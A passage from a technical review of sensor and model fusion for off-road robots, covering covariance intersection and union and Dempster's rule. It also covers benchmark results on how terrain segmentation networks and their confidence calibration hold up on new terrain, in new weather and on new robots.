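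For example, suppose two models process the same camera image. One produces 9 units of evidence for firm ground and 1 for water, and the other produces 6 and 2. A second camera adds 3 for firm ground and 5 for water. PACT keeps the lower value for each class from the first camera, 6 and 1, so the totals are 9 for firm ground and 6 for water. After the method adds one unit per class as a starting point, firm ground gets 59%. Counting all three outputs separately would give 68%.

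Jin and colleagues tested the grouping on recorded data from people and robots working together, with vision-language models answering four prompts per camera. Copying each answer up to eight times changed none of the system's 720 responses for any model. The rule guarantees this by construction, so the result shows that the software works rather than that the decisions were good. A more useful finding came from handwriting data, where in 4 of 12 tests counting copies as separate evidence improved two standard measures of probability quality but made the scores worse at ranking which answers to trust. An engineer who looks only at the probability measures could conclude that double counting helps.

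A drawback of keeping the smallest value is that a second model cannot raise its group's total even when it adds information. PACT's groups also don't guarantee independence. Two cameras count as separate sources even if the same network processes both images and makes the same mistake on each.

### Two distances that do not match

The same problems arise with measurements. Suppose a laser scanner puts an obstacle at 12 m and a network that estimates depth from camera images puts it at 15 m, each plus or minus 1 m, meaning a standard deviation of 1 m. The usual method, inverse-variance fusion, weights each reading by 1 divided by its variance:

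fused variance = 1 / (1/1 + 1/1) = 0.5

fused distance = 0.5 × (12/1 + 15/1) = 13.5

The square root of 0.5 is about 0.7, so the result is 13.5 m plus or minus 0.7 m. That range, 12.8 to 14.2 m, excludes both readings. The variance formula does not use the readings, so readings of 12 m and 40 m would also give plus or minus 0.7 m. If the laser hit tall grass and the camera network measured the rock behind it, both readings are right and 13.5 m falls in the empty space between the grass and the rock.

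*On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid (MEE) Problems* (Bochardt and Uhlmann, 2010) gives two conditions under which the method is safe. Each estimate must be consistent, meaning that its stated variance is at least as large as its real average squared error, and the errors must be independent. Engineers can usually make estimates consistent by overstating the variance, but Bochardt and Uhlmann argue that nobody can normally guarantee independence. Temperature and vibration affect a sensor's successive readings in similar ways, and readings that go through the same approximate coordinate conversion share its errors.

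A simple test can flag the conflict before fusion by dividing the squared difference between the readings by the sum of their variances. The result, called the squared Mahalanobis distance, is 3² / (1 + 1) = 4.5 here. If both estimates were consistent, with independent, normally distributed errors, a value at least this large would occur about 3.4% of the time. A threshold of 3.84, which 5% of consistent pairs exceed, flags the conflict, but a threshold of 6.63, which 1% exceed, misses it.

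Bochardt and Uhlmann stress that the user has to set such a limit, because it is impossible to tell a fault from a rare event by the numbers alone. The choice matters on a robot that makes thousands of comparisons. On a map of 250 by 250 cells with two height readings in each, the 5% threshold would flag about 3,100 healthy cells in every update.

Correlated errors make the test too lenient. If the two sensors' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their difference should have a variance of 0.4 rather than 2, and the statistic should be 22.5 rather than 4.5. The test also misses any error that both sensors share, since two readings of 15 m agree even if the obstacle is at 12 m.

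### Covariance intersection and covariance union

Two methods replace plain fusion when one of its conditions fails. Applied to the readings of 12 m and 15 m, they give:

| Method | Fused distance | Range | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse variance | 13.5 ± 0.7 m | 12.8 to 14.2 m | Both estimates consistent, errors independent |
| Covariance intersection | 13.5 ± 1.0 m | 12.5 to 14.5 m | Both estimates consistent |
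| Covariance union | 13.5 ± 1.8 m | 11.7 to 15.3 m | At least one estimate consistent |

Covariance intersection handles unknown correlation. It picks a weight ω between 0 and 1 and computes

fused variance = 1 / (ω/A + (1 − ω)/B)

where A and B are the two variances. When both are 1, the result is 1 for any ω, so the second sensor brings no gain in precision. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses the same pair of variances to show why. Independent errors would justify a variance of 0.5, but if the errors are identical, averaging the readings removes none of them and the true variance is still 1.

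When two estimates are of a single number, covariance intersection never does better than the more precise one. It helps when sensors are precise in different directions. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of radar, which measures distance well and sideways position less well, and a camera, which does the opposite. If each has a standard deviation of 1 m in its good direction and 3 m in its bad one, covariance intersection gives about 1.3 m in both directions, and fusion that assumes independence gives 0.95 m.

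*State Estimation* (2026) criticises covariance intersection as pessimistic because it treats all sources as totally correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain. Bochardt and Uhlmann show that estimating the correlation instead is safe only if the estimate is exactly right, so erring on the high side, as engineers do with variances, does not make it safe.

For example, suppose two sensors have independent errors with standard deviations of 1 m and 2 m, but the software assumes a correlation of 0.9. The supposedly optimal formula then gives the better sensor a weight of 1.57 and the worse one −0.57. The calculated standard deviation of the combined estimate is 0.74 m, but the real one is 1.94 m, nearly twice that of the better sensor alone. According to *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024), the theory for completely unknown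 correlation is mature, but methods for partly known correlation are still under development.

Covariance intersection does not resolve the conflict between 12 m and 15 m, since its range still excludes both. Covariance union does, by assuming only that one of the two estimates is consistent, without knowing which. It looks for a distance u and the smallest variance U that would be honest in either case:

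U ≥ A + (u − 12)² and U ≥ B + (u − 15)²

With A and B both equal to 1, the solution is u = 13.5 and U = 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, which gives a standard deviation of 1.8 m. A robot that brakes for the near end of the range now plans for an obstacle at 11.7 m instead of 12.8 m. The centre of the range is still a poor guess, since the obstacle is probably near 12 m or near 15 m. Covariance union does not protect the robot if both sensors are wrong.

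### Zadeh's objection

With three or more classes, multiplying two models' scores can select a class that neither model favoured. If model A gives firm ground 0.9, mud 0.1 and water 0, while model B gives water 0.9, mud 0.1 and firm ground 0, the products are 0 for firm ground, 0 for water and 0.01 for mud. Rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives mud a score of 1.

Lotfi Zadeh used a case like this to criticize Dempster–Shafer theory, in which a source can assign weight to a set of possibilities, such as "firm ground or mud", as well as to single ones. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights from two sources, discards the products of contradictory claims, and rescales the rest.

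In Zadeh's example (worked through in R Project's *Zadeh Example*), one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. Another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Combining the two opinions with Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain, although both doctors considered it very unlikely. Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) prove in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again* that the rule reduces to Bayes' rule when the probabilities are precise, so multiplying softmax scores is open to the same objection.

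One reply is that the zeros cause the problem. Dubois and Prade (1985), in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions*, showed that replacing a zero with a very small value can greatly change the result. If each model gives 0.01 to the other's top class and 0.09 to mud, mud ends up at 31%, slightly behind the other two classes. If each model lowers that 0.01 to 0.0001 and adds the difference to mud, mud rises to 98%. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, but it can easily output 0.0001. Expected calibration error, when measured on each prediction's top score, does not test whether such small values are accurate.

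According to R Project, Rolf Haenni offered another reply in 2005, arguing that Zadeh had modelled the situation wrongly. Each doctor considered only two diseases, so the zero for the third may mean only that the doctor left it off the list. R Project's own version of the problem gives each doctor a separate list, which produces odds of 50 to 1 against a tumour. *DSmT*, which presents a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original unsolved.

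Haenni's point matters in practice for robots. A network whose class list lacks water cannot give water a score, and software that records the missing score as zero rules water out no matter how confident the other network is.

Defenders of the rule also recommend checking how much the sources conflict before combining them, or discounting each source according to its reliability. Discounting both models by 10% moves 10% of each model's weight to "don't know". Mud then falls from 100% to 13%, and firm ground and water get 41% each. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that no theory determines beforehand when to trust the result. Past checks, such as the 88% and 60% above, can supply the discounts only while conditions stay the same.

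Glenn Shafer, whose 1976 book established Dempster-Shafer theory, limited Dempster's rule to combining "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), he recalls that many readers found this guidance insufficient and answers that Bayesian conditioning needs the same intuitive judgement of independence. Two networks that share a backbone do not meet this condition.

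Other rules differ in what they do with the discarded weight, which is 0.99 in the robot example. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several of them on the same numbers, and *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes the one by Philippe Smets:

| Rule | Result for the robot example |
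| --- | --- |
| Dempster | Mud 1 |
| Smets | Mud 0.01, with 0.99 left as conflict |
| Yager | Mud 0.01, "any of the three" 0.99 |
| Dubois and Prade | "Firm or water" 0.81, "firm or mud" 0.09, "water or mud" 0.09, mud 0.01 |

Smets allowed for the true label being missing from the list, so the 0.99 conflict can be a sign of that, but it can also arise because one model is wrong. Dubois and Prade's rule keeps both candidate labels when the sources contradict each other, roughly as covariance union does for distances.

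A planner then needs a rule for "firm ground or water". If the rule is to treat it as water, the robot avoids all 100 disputed patches at both of the sites described earlier. This keeps it out of the water at site 2 but sends it on a detour around firm ground at site 1.

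## Tests of segmentation models on new terrain, weather and robots

Researchers measure how much accuracy a network loses at a new site because theory does not predict it. They train the network on one set of labelled images, test it on another set that differs in some planned way, and compare its accuracy on the two sets. The measured loss depends a good deal on how the test images differ from the training images.

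### Three test designs

Synthetic corruption uses software to add fog, noise, blur or darkness to labeled images. The labels stay valid because the scene has not changed, so any drop in the score comes from the corruption. The method needs no new images or labels, and the ImageNet-C benchmark made it standard for image classifiers in 2019. However, software fog may not affect a network as real fog does.

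Researchers can also hold out a combination of conditions within one dataset, for example by training on rainy days and clear nights and then testing on rainy nights. The images are real, and the cameras and labelling rules stay the same. But the rainy nights usually come from different places than the training images, so the drop in accuracy combines the effects of weather and location.

Testing a model on another dataset or robot changes most conditions at once, including the camera, its mounting, the location and often the labelling rules. This kind of test most closely matches the situation of a team that puts a ready-made network on its own robot. When the score falls, the team cannot tell from the score alone which change caused the drop.

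### Synthetic weather against real weather

*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) tested whether corrupted images lead to the same conclusions as real bad weather. It studied monocular SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) rather than segmentation. Monocular SLAM software works out a robot's path and builds a map from the images of a single moving camera. A robot that places terrain labels on a map needs such an estimate of its position to put them in the right place.

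The study compared three systems. ORB-SLAM2 tracks distinctive points picked out by hand-written rules. DPVO and DROID-SLAM use neural networks to match image regions from frame to frame, and DROID-SLAM also re-optimises the whole path so far. The study tested them on 115 corrupted versions of one drive from KITTI, a dataset of road driving. Of these, 65 applied a filter to the flat image, 35 used the depth or physical structure of the scene, and 15 combined two effects. Some runs are missing from the archive, so the totals below are smaller.

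| Corruption | ORB-SLAM2 produced a path | More accurate learned system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat filters, such as brightness, noise and blur | 37 of 63 runs | DPVO in 30 of 43 comparisons |
| Scene-based effects, such as fog, rain and low light | 15 of 23 runs | DROID-SLAM in 33 of 33 |
| Combinations, such as rain with changed contrast | 10 of 15 runs | DROID-SLAM in 14 of 15 |

ORB-SLAM2 produced no usable path in 39 of 101 runs. The learned systems always produced one, but under the scene-based and combined effects it was often wrong by more than 100 m. A robot can respond to lost tracking by stopping or switching to another sensor, but a smooth, wrong path gives it no sign of failure. Some of the error was not due to the corruption, because the learned systems also drifted on clean images. Over 11 clean KITTI drives, the median error was 64.9 m for DPVO and 82.0 m for DROID-SLAM,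 compared with 8.2 m for ORB-SLAM2.

The table also shows how much the choice of corruption matters. An engineer who tested only flat filters would pick DPVO, and one who tested scene-based effects would pick DROID-SLAM. Thomas and colleagues then ran both on real recordings from the 4Seasons dataset:

| Synthetic condition | Winner and margin | Real condition | Winner and margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
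| Rain with contrast | DROID-SLAM by 18.0 m | Rainy afternoon | DROID-SLAM by 16.4 m |
| Fog with contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.3 m | Cloudy winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 5.2 m |
| Brightness with contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.5 m | Cloudy evening | DPVO by 10.9 m |

The system that did best under the simple lighting corruption was not the best in the evening. A uniform change of brightness leaves out sensor noise, automatic exposure, headlights and light that varies across the scene. A higher severity setting also does not always produce a larger error. DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 m to 87.9 m as the synthetic rain went from lightest to heaviest.

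The two matches come from only three comparisons. The corrupted images all come from one drive with one run per condition, and the real recordings come from other routes with another camera, so a 2 m margin might not hold if the tests were repeated. Still, the result fits what Thomas and colleagues report from earlier work on segmentation, where synthetic and real scores agreed well overall but not for every type of corruption. Corrupted images are useful for finding weaknesses but are a poor basis for choosing between two networks for night work.

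### Unseen combinations of weather, time and road

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used only real images in *OT-Drive*. One dataset, ORFD, has about 12,000 off-road images from 30 scenes, with every pixel marked as traversable or not. They sorted the scenes by weather, time of day and road type, and used only combinations missing from the training images for one part of the test. They did the same with ORAD-3D, which has 57,000 images from 142 scenes, and also trained on ORFD and tested on ORAD-3D. Each entry below gives the mIoU, from 0 to 100, for familiar combinations and then for unseen ones.

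| Model | ORFD | ORAD-3D | Trained on ORFD, tested on ORAD-3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OFF-Net | 92.25 → 68.42 | 88.29 → 85.83 | 88.24 → 72.85 |
| M2F2-Net | 91.31 → 69.01 | 89.60 → 86.67 | 88.02 → 75.80 |
| ROD | 93.73 → 88.81 | 77.29 → 69.42 | 80.73 → 75.65 |
| OT-Drive | 95.42 → 95.16 | 90.93 → 89.89 | 89.72 → 89.79 |

OFF-Net and M2F2-Net combine the colour image with surface normals, which give the direction each patch of ground faces. ROD uses only the colour image and starts from a large pretrained network. OT-Drive, the new method, uses the colour image and surface normals and adds a pretrained model that matches images with text.

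OT-Drive first classifies the scene. If it gives rain a probability of 0.8, night 0.9 and gravel 0.7, it multiplies these to get about 0.50 for the combination "rain, night, gravel". The training images need to include rain, night and gravel, but not together. For every combination, the system stores two reference vectors derived from text, one for traversable ground and one for everything else. It averages each type of vector across the combinations, weighted by their probabilities, to get two "scene anchors" for the current image.

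The system then assigns the image patches to the two anchors by optimal transport, which here minimises the total mismatch between the patches' features and their anchors while giving each anchor a fixed share of the patches. It sets these shares beforehand from rough segmentations by the colour and surface-normal branches. If the colour branch gives traversable ground 0.4 and the rest 0.6, while the other branch gives 0.7 and 0.3, the system takes the larger value for each class, 0.7 and 0.6, and rescales them to 54% and 46%. It repeats the assignment with the surface normals and averages the two results before drawing the final mask. Taking the larger value favours the more confident branch, which is a risk if that branch is wrong.

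Most of the gain comes from the text anchors. Adding them raised the network's score on the unseen ORFD combinations from 73.06 to 94.09. Optimal transport, which gives the method its name, added 0.06 points, and estimating weather, time and road type separately added another 1.01. On ORAD-3D, the same three steps added 5.73, 0.39 and 0.24 points.

The large drops on ORFD were measured on only two scenes. The unseen test set has about 700 images, but images from one drive look much alike. OFF-Net could have reached roughly its average in the table by scoring its usual 92 on one scene and about 45 on the other. Zhao and colleagues also observed that the models that use surface normals performed well at night and badly on snow, while the colour-only model did the reverse. The ranking of these models therefore depends on whether the held-out scenes are dark or snowy.

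The ranking changes on ORAD-3D. ROD, which came second on ORFD, is last by a wide margin even on familiar combinations, and OFF-Net loses only 2.5 points on unseen ones. One possible reason is that ORAD-3D has 102 training scenes and ORFD has 21, so all the models trained on more varied data, though the test scenes also differ. ORAD-3D is also a small test, with only four unseen scenes.

In the transfer test, ROD scored higher on the full ORAD-3D test set after training on ORFD (79.97) than after training on ORAD-3D itself (75.92), even though ORAD-3D has nearly five times as many training images. Its weakness on ORAD-3D is therefore probably due more to how it trained on that dataset than to difficult terrain. OFF-Net, as expected, scored 2.3 points lower overall when trained on ORFD instead of ORAD-3D, and nearly all of that loss was in the unseen combinations.

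OT-Drive's scores barely changed in any of the tests. But it recognises scenes from a fixed list of weather, times of day and road types, so it would have to match a flooded track or a burnt forest to something on the list. It also gives only a yes or no for each pixel, so its output doesn't show whether an obstacle is a bush or a pond.

### A different robot

The GOOSE team's 2024 test of car-trained networks on an excavator and a Spot robot gave much lower scores for fine classes than for the broad categories described earlier. Hagmanns and colleagues report that further training on the new robots' images raised the class mIoU of DDRNet, a fast segmentation network, by 39.79 points to 47.28, which implies a starting score of 7.49.

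| Test images | DDRNet trained on the car only | After further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both new robots | 7.49 | 47.28 |
| Excavator | 2.90 | 28.29 |
| Spot | 10.07 | 49.63 |

Mortimer and colleagues report that DDRNet scored 46.53 on the car's own test images, so it kept about a sixth of its score on the new robots. The score is an average over 64 classes, many of them so rare that their IoU is 0, and mixing up gravel and soil counts as much as mixing up gravel and a truck. The low score therefore does not mean that 93% of the pixels were wrong. With only the broad categories, the starting score was 36.79.

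The score on the car also poorly predicted the score on the new robots. PP-LiteSeg, another fast network, scored slightly lower than DDRNet on the car, at 45.09, but started at 15.12 on the new robots, twice DDRNet's score.

After further training for the new robots, the broad-category versions of PP-LiteSeg and DDRNet scored 55.75 and 49.75 on the car's test images, compared with 67.21 and 70.23 for the versions trained only for the car. If both papers averaged over the same categories, the networks lost about 11 and 20 points on the car while learning the new robots.

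Camera height explains part of the difference between robots, because a network trained on images from one height learns what terrain looks like from that height. Suppose a puddle stretches from 5 m to 6 m ahead. A camera 0.5 m above the ground views it at a shallow angle, so it takes up 0.9° of the vertical field of view, compared with 4.4° from 3 m up. Tall grass also blocks a low camera's view of whatever is behind it.

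The cameras also differ in horizontal field of view, which is 59° for the car's labelled images and 110° for one of the two Spot set-ups. In images of the same width, the wider lens makes an object near the centre about 2.5 times smaller in width and height (tan 55° is about 2.5 times tan 29.5°), so a person covers about a sixth as many pixels. On the excavator, where the ground fills most of the view, Hagmanns and colleagues found that vegetation classes are harder to tell apart and that easy classes such as sky appear less often.

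Later results on the GOOSE data are much better, but they don't measure how well a model works on a robot it wasn't trained on. Zhang won the 2025 challenge on laser scans with a network that shares most of its weights between robots and keeps separate settings for each. Its best validation scores were 0.87 on the car, 0.75 on the excavator and 0.87 on Spot, up from 0.83, 0.66 and 0.71 for the standard network. The advertised improvement of up to 22.59% is relative, and corresponds to the increase of 0.16 on Spot. On the excavator, the standard network labelled 92% of the points correctly but had an IoU of 0.07 for obstacles, and the best version reached only 0.11.

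*Technical Report for ICRA 2025 GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (Hsu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a winning mIoU of 84.8 on nine classes, which the organisers had merged from the original 64. For 2026 the organisers scored 56 fine classes and 11 broad ones and averaged the two results. That year's runner-up reached 75.40, probably a lower score because the label set was harder, not because the networks were worse. The official baseline scored 29.22.

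Entrants in 2026 could train on 11,234 labelled images that covered all four camera set-ups in the test. Their scores show how well a network can perform on several robots after training on labelled images from each, but not how well it would perform on a new robot.

### How far broad pretraining closes the gap

Vision foundation models are the main hope for reducing the need for labels. Meta trained DINOv3 on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Meta's SAM 3 outlines objects from a point, a box or a phrase. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) won the 2026 GOOSE 2D challenge with a model built on DINOv3, which they describe in *Technical Report for ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge*. The runners-up also built on DINOv3.

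The runners-up, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge*, compared pretrained backbones under the same output layers and training recipe:

| Backbone | Pretraining | Parameters | Validation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SwinV2-Giant | Labelled images | 3.0 billion | 66.05 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | Filling in hidden parts of images | 0.66 billion | 68.64 |
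| InternImage-H | Large-scale training with labels | 1.08 billion | 72.64 |
| SigLIP2-Giant | Images with captions | 1.87 billion | 72.90 |
| DINOv3 ViT-H+ | Images without labels | 0.84 billion | 74.68 |

The largest backbone scored lowest, so the type of pretraining seems to matter more than size. The backbones differ by at most 8.6 points, though, and the weakest is 37 points above the official baseline. Most of the gap between the baseline's 29 and the best score of 75 therefore has other causes, such as long training on images from every robot.

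*SAM3 Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, 2026) describes the fourth-place entry, which used SAM 3, and gives a more direct comparison. On the challenge's development leaderboard, SegFormer, an older network that Wang trained in full, scored 50.0. SAM 3 scored 50.4 when Wang trained only a small decoder on top of its unchanged image encoder, and 53.7 when Wang also trained the encoder's upper layers. SAM 3, a foundation model, needed much less training than SegFormer but improved the score by less than 4 points.

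SAM 3 segmented images poorly when Wang prompted it with only a class name. Given the prompt "water", it labeled almost every textured region as water. The masks became clean once Wang also supplied a box around each object, but those boxes came from human annotations, which a robot on a new site would not have. Wang used the masks only as extra training data.

Both teams also tested random colour changes during training, a common way to prepare a network for different weather and light. With SAM 3, this gave the largest single gain, 0.86 points. With DINOv3, removing the colour changes slightly improved the score, from 74.68 to 74.83. Wang and colleagues suggest that DINOv3's pretraining images already contained such variation. This is plausible, but the challenge combines all weather into one score, so its results cannot confirm it. Bad conditions can still cause trouble. One of the weakest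 scenes for Wang's SAM 3 model was a cluttered winter one, which scored 32.8, compared with 96.6 for one of the best.

Foundation models do very well without any off-road training when they only have to tell whether ground is passable. *OTAS* (Schwaiger, Thalhammer and colleagues, 2025) combined three of them, DINOv2, CLIP and SAM 2, and described the target with words such as "gravel", "road" and "dirt". It scored an IoU of 94.34 on ORFD, slightly above the 94.10 of the best ORFD-trained network listed in the paper.

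On RELLIS-3D, an off-road dataset, the same approach scored 48.48 at telling dirt, water, asphalt, bush, mud and rubble apart. Networks trained for that dataset reach about 75 on some classes. The comparison is a little unfair to the method because Schwaiger and colleagues left out the final step that sharpens the masks, which had added 7 points on ORFD. Replacing DINOv2 with the newer DINOv3 barely changed the score (48.44). All versions used the same CLIP model to connect image regions with words, and that connection is probably the weak point.

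*FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) keeps a small DINOv3 network frozen and trains only an output layer, 0.9% of the backbone's size, to score how passable each image patch is. One version learned from human labels in three off-road datasets. Three others learned from recordings of an all-terrain vehicle, treating ground it had driven over as passable. One of these used only the wheel track, and the other two extended the track to the surrounding surface, using SAM 3 or clusters of similar-looking patches. None of the versions trained on RELLIS-3D or on data from the Clearpath Husky robot that later drove with them.

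| Source of labels | IoU on RELLIS-3D | AUROC on RELLIS-3D | Driver interventions in about 1.1 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotators | 0.824 | 0.985 | 7 |
| Track extended with SAM 3 | 0.749 | 0.956 | 3 |
| Track extended with clusters | 0.418 | 0.948 | 3 |
| Wheel track only | 0.366 | 0.639 | 8 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passable patch scores higher than a randomly chosen impassable one. All four versions used the same frozen features, yet their results ranged from near-useless to very good, so pretraining has not removed the need for suitable labels. With such labels, the features transferred to an unfamiliar dataset without further training.

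In these tests, broad pretraining closes most of the gap when a model only has to judge whether ground is passable. It also gives models a better starting point for identifying terrain types, but good results there still depend on labelled images from similar places and robots. The evidence on weather is more limited because there are few scores for particular conditions, and OT-Drive's come from a handful of scenes.

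### What mIoU hides

A model can have a high mean score and still score very low on a hazard. When Mortimer and colleagues tested DDRNet on images from their car, its mIoU over broad categories was 70.23, but its IoU for water was 9.23. Raising the IoU for water by seven points would add only 0.7 points to a mean over ten categories, so a team that optimises the mean has little reason to work on water.

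Water is still hard to segment in 2026. Wang's final model reached an IoU of 91.58 for people, 47.27 for water, 28.44 for animals and 0 for moss. If missed and wrongly added pixels are equally common, an IoU of 47 means that the model finds about 64% of the water and that 36% of what it labels as water is something else. A gain in the mean can also hide a loss in one class, as when colour changes raised the mean IoU by 0.86 points but cut the IoU for moss from 9.93 to 0.01.

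The network with the highest mIoU can do worse than others on the class that matters most to a particular robot. *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (Choi and An, 2026) compares 15 networks on RUGD and RELLIS-3D, two older off-road datasets, after merging their labels into six groups. The paper's own network had the highest mIoU on RELLIS-3D, 75.39, but scored only 37.26 on the group that contains mud and rubble. FastSCNN, a much simpler network, had a lower mIoU, 69.27, but scored 56.49 on that group. A team whose robot gets stuck in mud might reasonably prefer FastSCNN.

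Merging labels can hide a network's failure to detect a particular hazard. Choi and An put water and bushes into one "forbidden" group, which suits a robot that must avoid both, but the group's score of 73.56 does not show how much of the water the network finds.

The choice of labels alone can also change the mIoU. Bhurtel (2026), in *RMAE ProGRess Advancing Semantic Segmentation in Unstructured Environments*, reports 57.41 for one method on RELLIS-3D and 78.95 on a version of the same dataset with coarser labels. Scores on different datasets are hard to compare for the same reason. On ADE20K, a general collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mIoU of 63.0 for a decoder on frozen features. The same family of models scores higher on GOOSE, but this does not show that off-road scenes are easier to segment.

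A good score on RELLIS-3D is also weak evidence of how a model will perform in different weather. Mortimer and colleagues point out that all the dataset's scenes come from a single environment, with fairly constant lighting.

Disagreement between annotators about where a boundary belongs lowers IoU most for small objects. If two annotators outline a square puddle 20 pixels wide, and one draws the edge two pixels further out on every side, the IoU between their outlines is 400/576, or 0.69, although both may be right. For a puddle 200 pixels wide, the same disagreement gives 0.96. A network cannot reliably score higher than the level at which people agree, which can be low for small objects.

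Objects that look small in an image are also often distant. A person 5 m away covers about 36 times as many pixels as a person 30 m away, and so counts about 36 times as much in the IoU, which pools pixels over the whole test set. A network could miss most people beyond 20 m, whom a fast vehicle needs to detect, and still have a high IoU for people.

Networks may rank differently on a robot than on a benchmark. In the tests by Bonilla and colleagues, the version trained on human labels was the best on RELLIS-3D, but it needed seven interventions on the Husky, against three for each of the two versions that extended the wheel track. The version with clusters had an IoU of only 0.418, but its AUROC of 0.948 suggests that it ranked patches well and that the fixed cut-off of 0.5 used for the IoU did not suit its scores. A planner that compares routes depends more on the ranking than on the cut-off.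 The trial covered one route on one day, so the difference between three and seven interventions could be partly luck.

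## Measurements of confidence when conditions change

If a network's confidence falls along with its accuracy, a robot can cope by slowing down or asking for help. Researchers check for this by measuring calibration on the same kinds of shifted data they use to measure accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), needs careful interpretation when every pixel counts as a prediction.

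### What a low calibration error can hide

*Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift* (Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2021) calculates ECE in the common way, by pooling the pixels of all test images. One of its test sets, the Cityscapes validation set of street scenes, has 500 images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, or about a billion predictions. So many predictions make the ECE look extremely precise, but neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so the number of images is a better guide to the amount of evidence. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* notes that methods borrowed from image classification treat pixels as independent, although calibration errors vary across an image and are often worst near object boundaries.

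Common, easy classes also dominate the average. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 pixels show sky, grass and track, and 1,000 show water. The network gives every pixel a confidence of 0.97 and is right on 97% of the easy pixels but only 47% of the water. Its overall accuracy is 96.5%, so the ECE is 0.5%. If it were right on 97.5% of the easy pixels, the ECE would be almost zero, because slight underconfidence on those pixels would cancel severe overconfidence on the water within the same bin.

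Small differences between low expected calibration errors (ECEs) mean little. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) measured ECEs of 0.007 and 0.024 for two networks but treats the gap as only indicative, partly because such small values depend on how the confidence bins are chosen.

A calibrated score can also be useless for finding mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be calibrated by giving the same average score to every input. A network that is right on 90% of pixels and gives all of them 0.9 has an ECE of zero, but its scores do not help a robot find the other 10%. Many studies therefore also measure whether wrong predictions get lower confidence than correct ones.

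### From classifiers to street scenes

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern networks are overconfident, but they tested them on data similar to the training data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues examined data that had shifted away from the training data. According to Lehmann and colleagues, that study found that temperature scaling worked on familiar data but frequently failed under even moderate shift. Cygert and colleagues report that it also found that ensembles, which average the outputs of separately trained networks, gave the best uncertainty estimates under shift.

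Cygert and colleagues then measured segmentation under a mild and a large shift. For the mild shift, they trained a network on Cityscapes, mostly daytime images in good weather, and tested it on BDD, a driving dataset that includes rain, snow and night. For the large shift, they trained a network on images from the video game GTA and tested it on Cityscapes. They also trained versions with random colour changes, and built ensembles of five networks that differed in their backbones and training images.

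| Trained on → tested on | Pixels correct | ECE | ECE with colour changes | ECE of five-network ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes → Cityscapes | 95.5% | 1.49% | 1.36% | 0.29% |
| Cityscapes → BDD | 83.9% | 9.55% | 5.07% | 1.09% |
| GTA → GTA | 96.6% | 0.16% | 0.21% | 1.02% |
| GTA → Cityscapes | 60.1% | 23.36% | 6.5% | 1.1% |

The network that was best calibrated on its own data was the worst calibrated after the shift. Colour changes during training, which add no computation afterwards, removed most of the calibration error in the harder test. The ensembles did better still, largely because of averaging, since their members had average ECEs of 4.56% on BDD and 6.08% on Cityscapes. When one network gives grass 0.95 and another gives water 0.95, the average is about 0.5 for each, so disagreement lowers the confidence. The GTA ensemble was worse calibrated than its members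 on GTA images (1.02% against 0.21%), probably because averaging also lowers confidence where the members were right.

These are good results for driving scenes, and they come at the price of running five networks on every frame.

### Foundation models in rain, fog and cloud

Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, repeated the exercise with a foundation model. They put a small decoder on the image encoder of Meta's SAM 2, trained the result on Cityscapes, and tested it on versions of Cityscapes with heavy synthetic rain or fog. The mIoU of the plain network fell from 76.6 to 46.7 in rain and 54.0 in fog. They compared its softmax confidence with four other ways of obtaining a score:

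| Method | How it works | ECE, clear | ECE, rain | ECE, fog | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | One pass with softmax | 0.95% | 5.09% | 3.09% | 59 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | Averages results for flipped and rescaled copies of the image | 1.76% | 0.84% | 7.46% | 203 ms |
| Dropout sampling | Averages ten passes, each with random units switched off | 1.30% | 5.33% | 5.67% | 656 ms |
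| Sub-ensemble | Averages ten decoders that share one encoder | 0.65% | 7.07% | 4.82% | 315 ms |
| Evidential learning | Trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class | 4.97% | 12.24% | 14.26% | 73 ms |

None of the four methods improved calibration in both rain and fog. A team that chose by the clear-weather column would pick the sub-ensemble, which was worse calibrated than the plain network in both rain and fog. Test-time augmentation was the best method in rain and the second worst in fog. Even on the data-centre GPU used for the timings, dropout sampling was slow enough that a robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 1.3 m while it processed one image.

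The sub-ensemble's poor result is consistent with the good results of Cygert and colleagues, who used ensembles of complete, separately trained networks. The sub-ensemble's decoders share an encoder, so they are likely to make the same mistakes in fog, as are any models with a common backbone.

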